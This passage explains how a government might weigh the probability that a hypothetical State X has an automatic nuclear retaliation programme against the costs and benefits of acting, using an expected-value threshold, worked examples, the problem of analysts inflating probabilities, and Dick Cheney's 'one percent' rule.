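To decide whether to act, a government needs to consider the consequences of acting as well as the probability that State X has the programme. Let *p* be that probability, *B* the harm that an action would prevent if the programme exists, and *C* the harm the action would cause if it doesn't. The action is worthwhile when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*).

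Asking State X about the general's speech through a diplomatic channel has few drawbacks. If *C* is 1 and *B* is 50, the threshold is about 2%, so a government should ask even at 7%. For building its own automatic launch system in response, if *C* and *B* are both 50, the threshold is 50%, and 7% is far below it. A *C* of 50 is probably too low, because State X might see the new system and decide that it needs one too.

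Both false alarms and missed weapons programmes can have terrible consequences, as the misjudgements of Iraq and of Soviet biological weapons showed. A government could reasonably act on weaker evidence when the action takes little effort and can be reversed, but demand much stronger evidence before entering a war or an arms race. It could also spend more on investigating State X, because higher stakes justify a more thorough search.

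But the stakes for the analyst's own country don't make the programme any more or less likely to exist. State X's own potential gains and losses are evidence, because they affect its motives. Fear of a decapitation strike makes automatic retaliation more attractive to a leader, while fear of a coup or a software fault makes it less attractive.

Analysts who raise the probability to be on the safe side also cause a practical problem, because the decision-maker may have already allowed for the same danger. Suppose a minister has taken the danger into account and decided to impose sanctions if the probability passes 30%. The analyst believes it is 9.5% but reports 40%, because missing a programme would be awful. The minister then imposes sanctions that neither of them would have chosen at 9.5%.

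In November 2001 Dick Cheney, then the US vice-president, separated the question of how likely a threat was from the question of how to respond to it, at least in principle. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, he said that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda to build a nuclear weapon, the government had to treat it as a certainty "in terms of our response". His rule is still too expensive, because if the 1% is accurate, the government will pay for a full response to 99 false alarms out of every 100.
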